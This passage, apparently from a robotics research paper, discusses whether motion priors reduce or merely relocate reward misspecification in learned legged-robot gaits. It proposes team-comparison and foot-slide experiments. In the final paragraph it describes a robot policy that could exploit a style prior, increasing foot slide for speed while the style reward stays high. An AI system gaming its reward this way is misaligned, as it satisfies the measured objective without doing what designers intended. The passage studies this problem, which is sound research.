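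All of the results come from one simulated robot and one sequence of training stages with a single random seed. They show that such failures can occur, but not how often.

### An experiment that could separate relocation from reduction

Current comparisons leave the question open, partly because they measure naturalness and cost of transport, which Li and colleagues warn often reflect the quality of the recordings more than the learning method. A smooth gait learned from an excellent clip is weak evidence of how many mistakes designers make when choosing clips for a new robot.

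A better test would give separate teams the same number of working hours and the same unfamiliar robots and tasks. Some teams would write style terms by hand, and others would build a motion prior. Each would stop when satisfied with its own measurements. Evaluators would then use blind ratings and hardware tests to count the unwanted gaits and judge their severity. If the teams with priors left as many serious faults as the others, now caused by clips, features or thresholds, that would support the view that priors move misspecification. Fewer or milder faults would support the view that priors reduce it, even if every remaining fault came from the data.

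A smaller experiment could distinguish copying from exploitation. Researchers could add a 5 cm foot slide to otherwise good walking clips, train policies with different weights on speed, and measure how far each policy's feet slide. A slide of about 5 cm at every weight would suggest copying. If the slide grew well beyond 5 cm as the weight on speed increased, while the style reward stayed high, the policy would be exploiting the prior.
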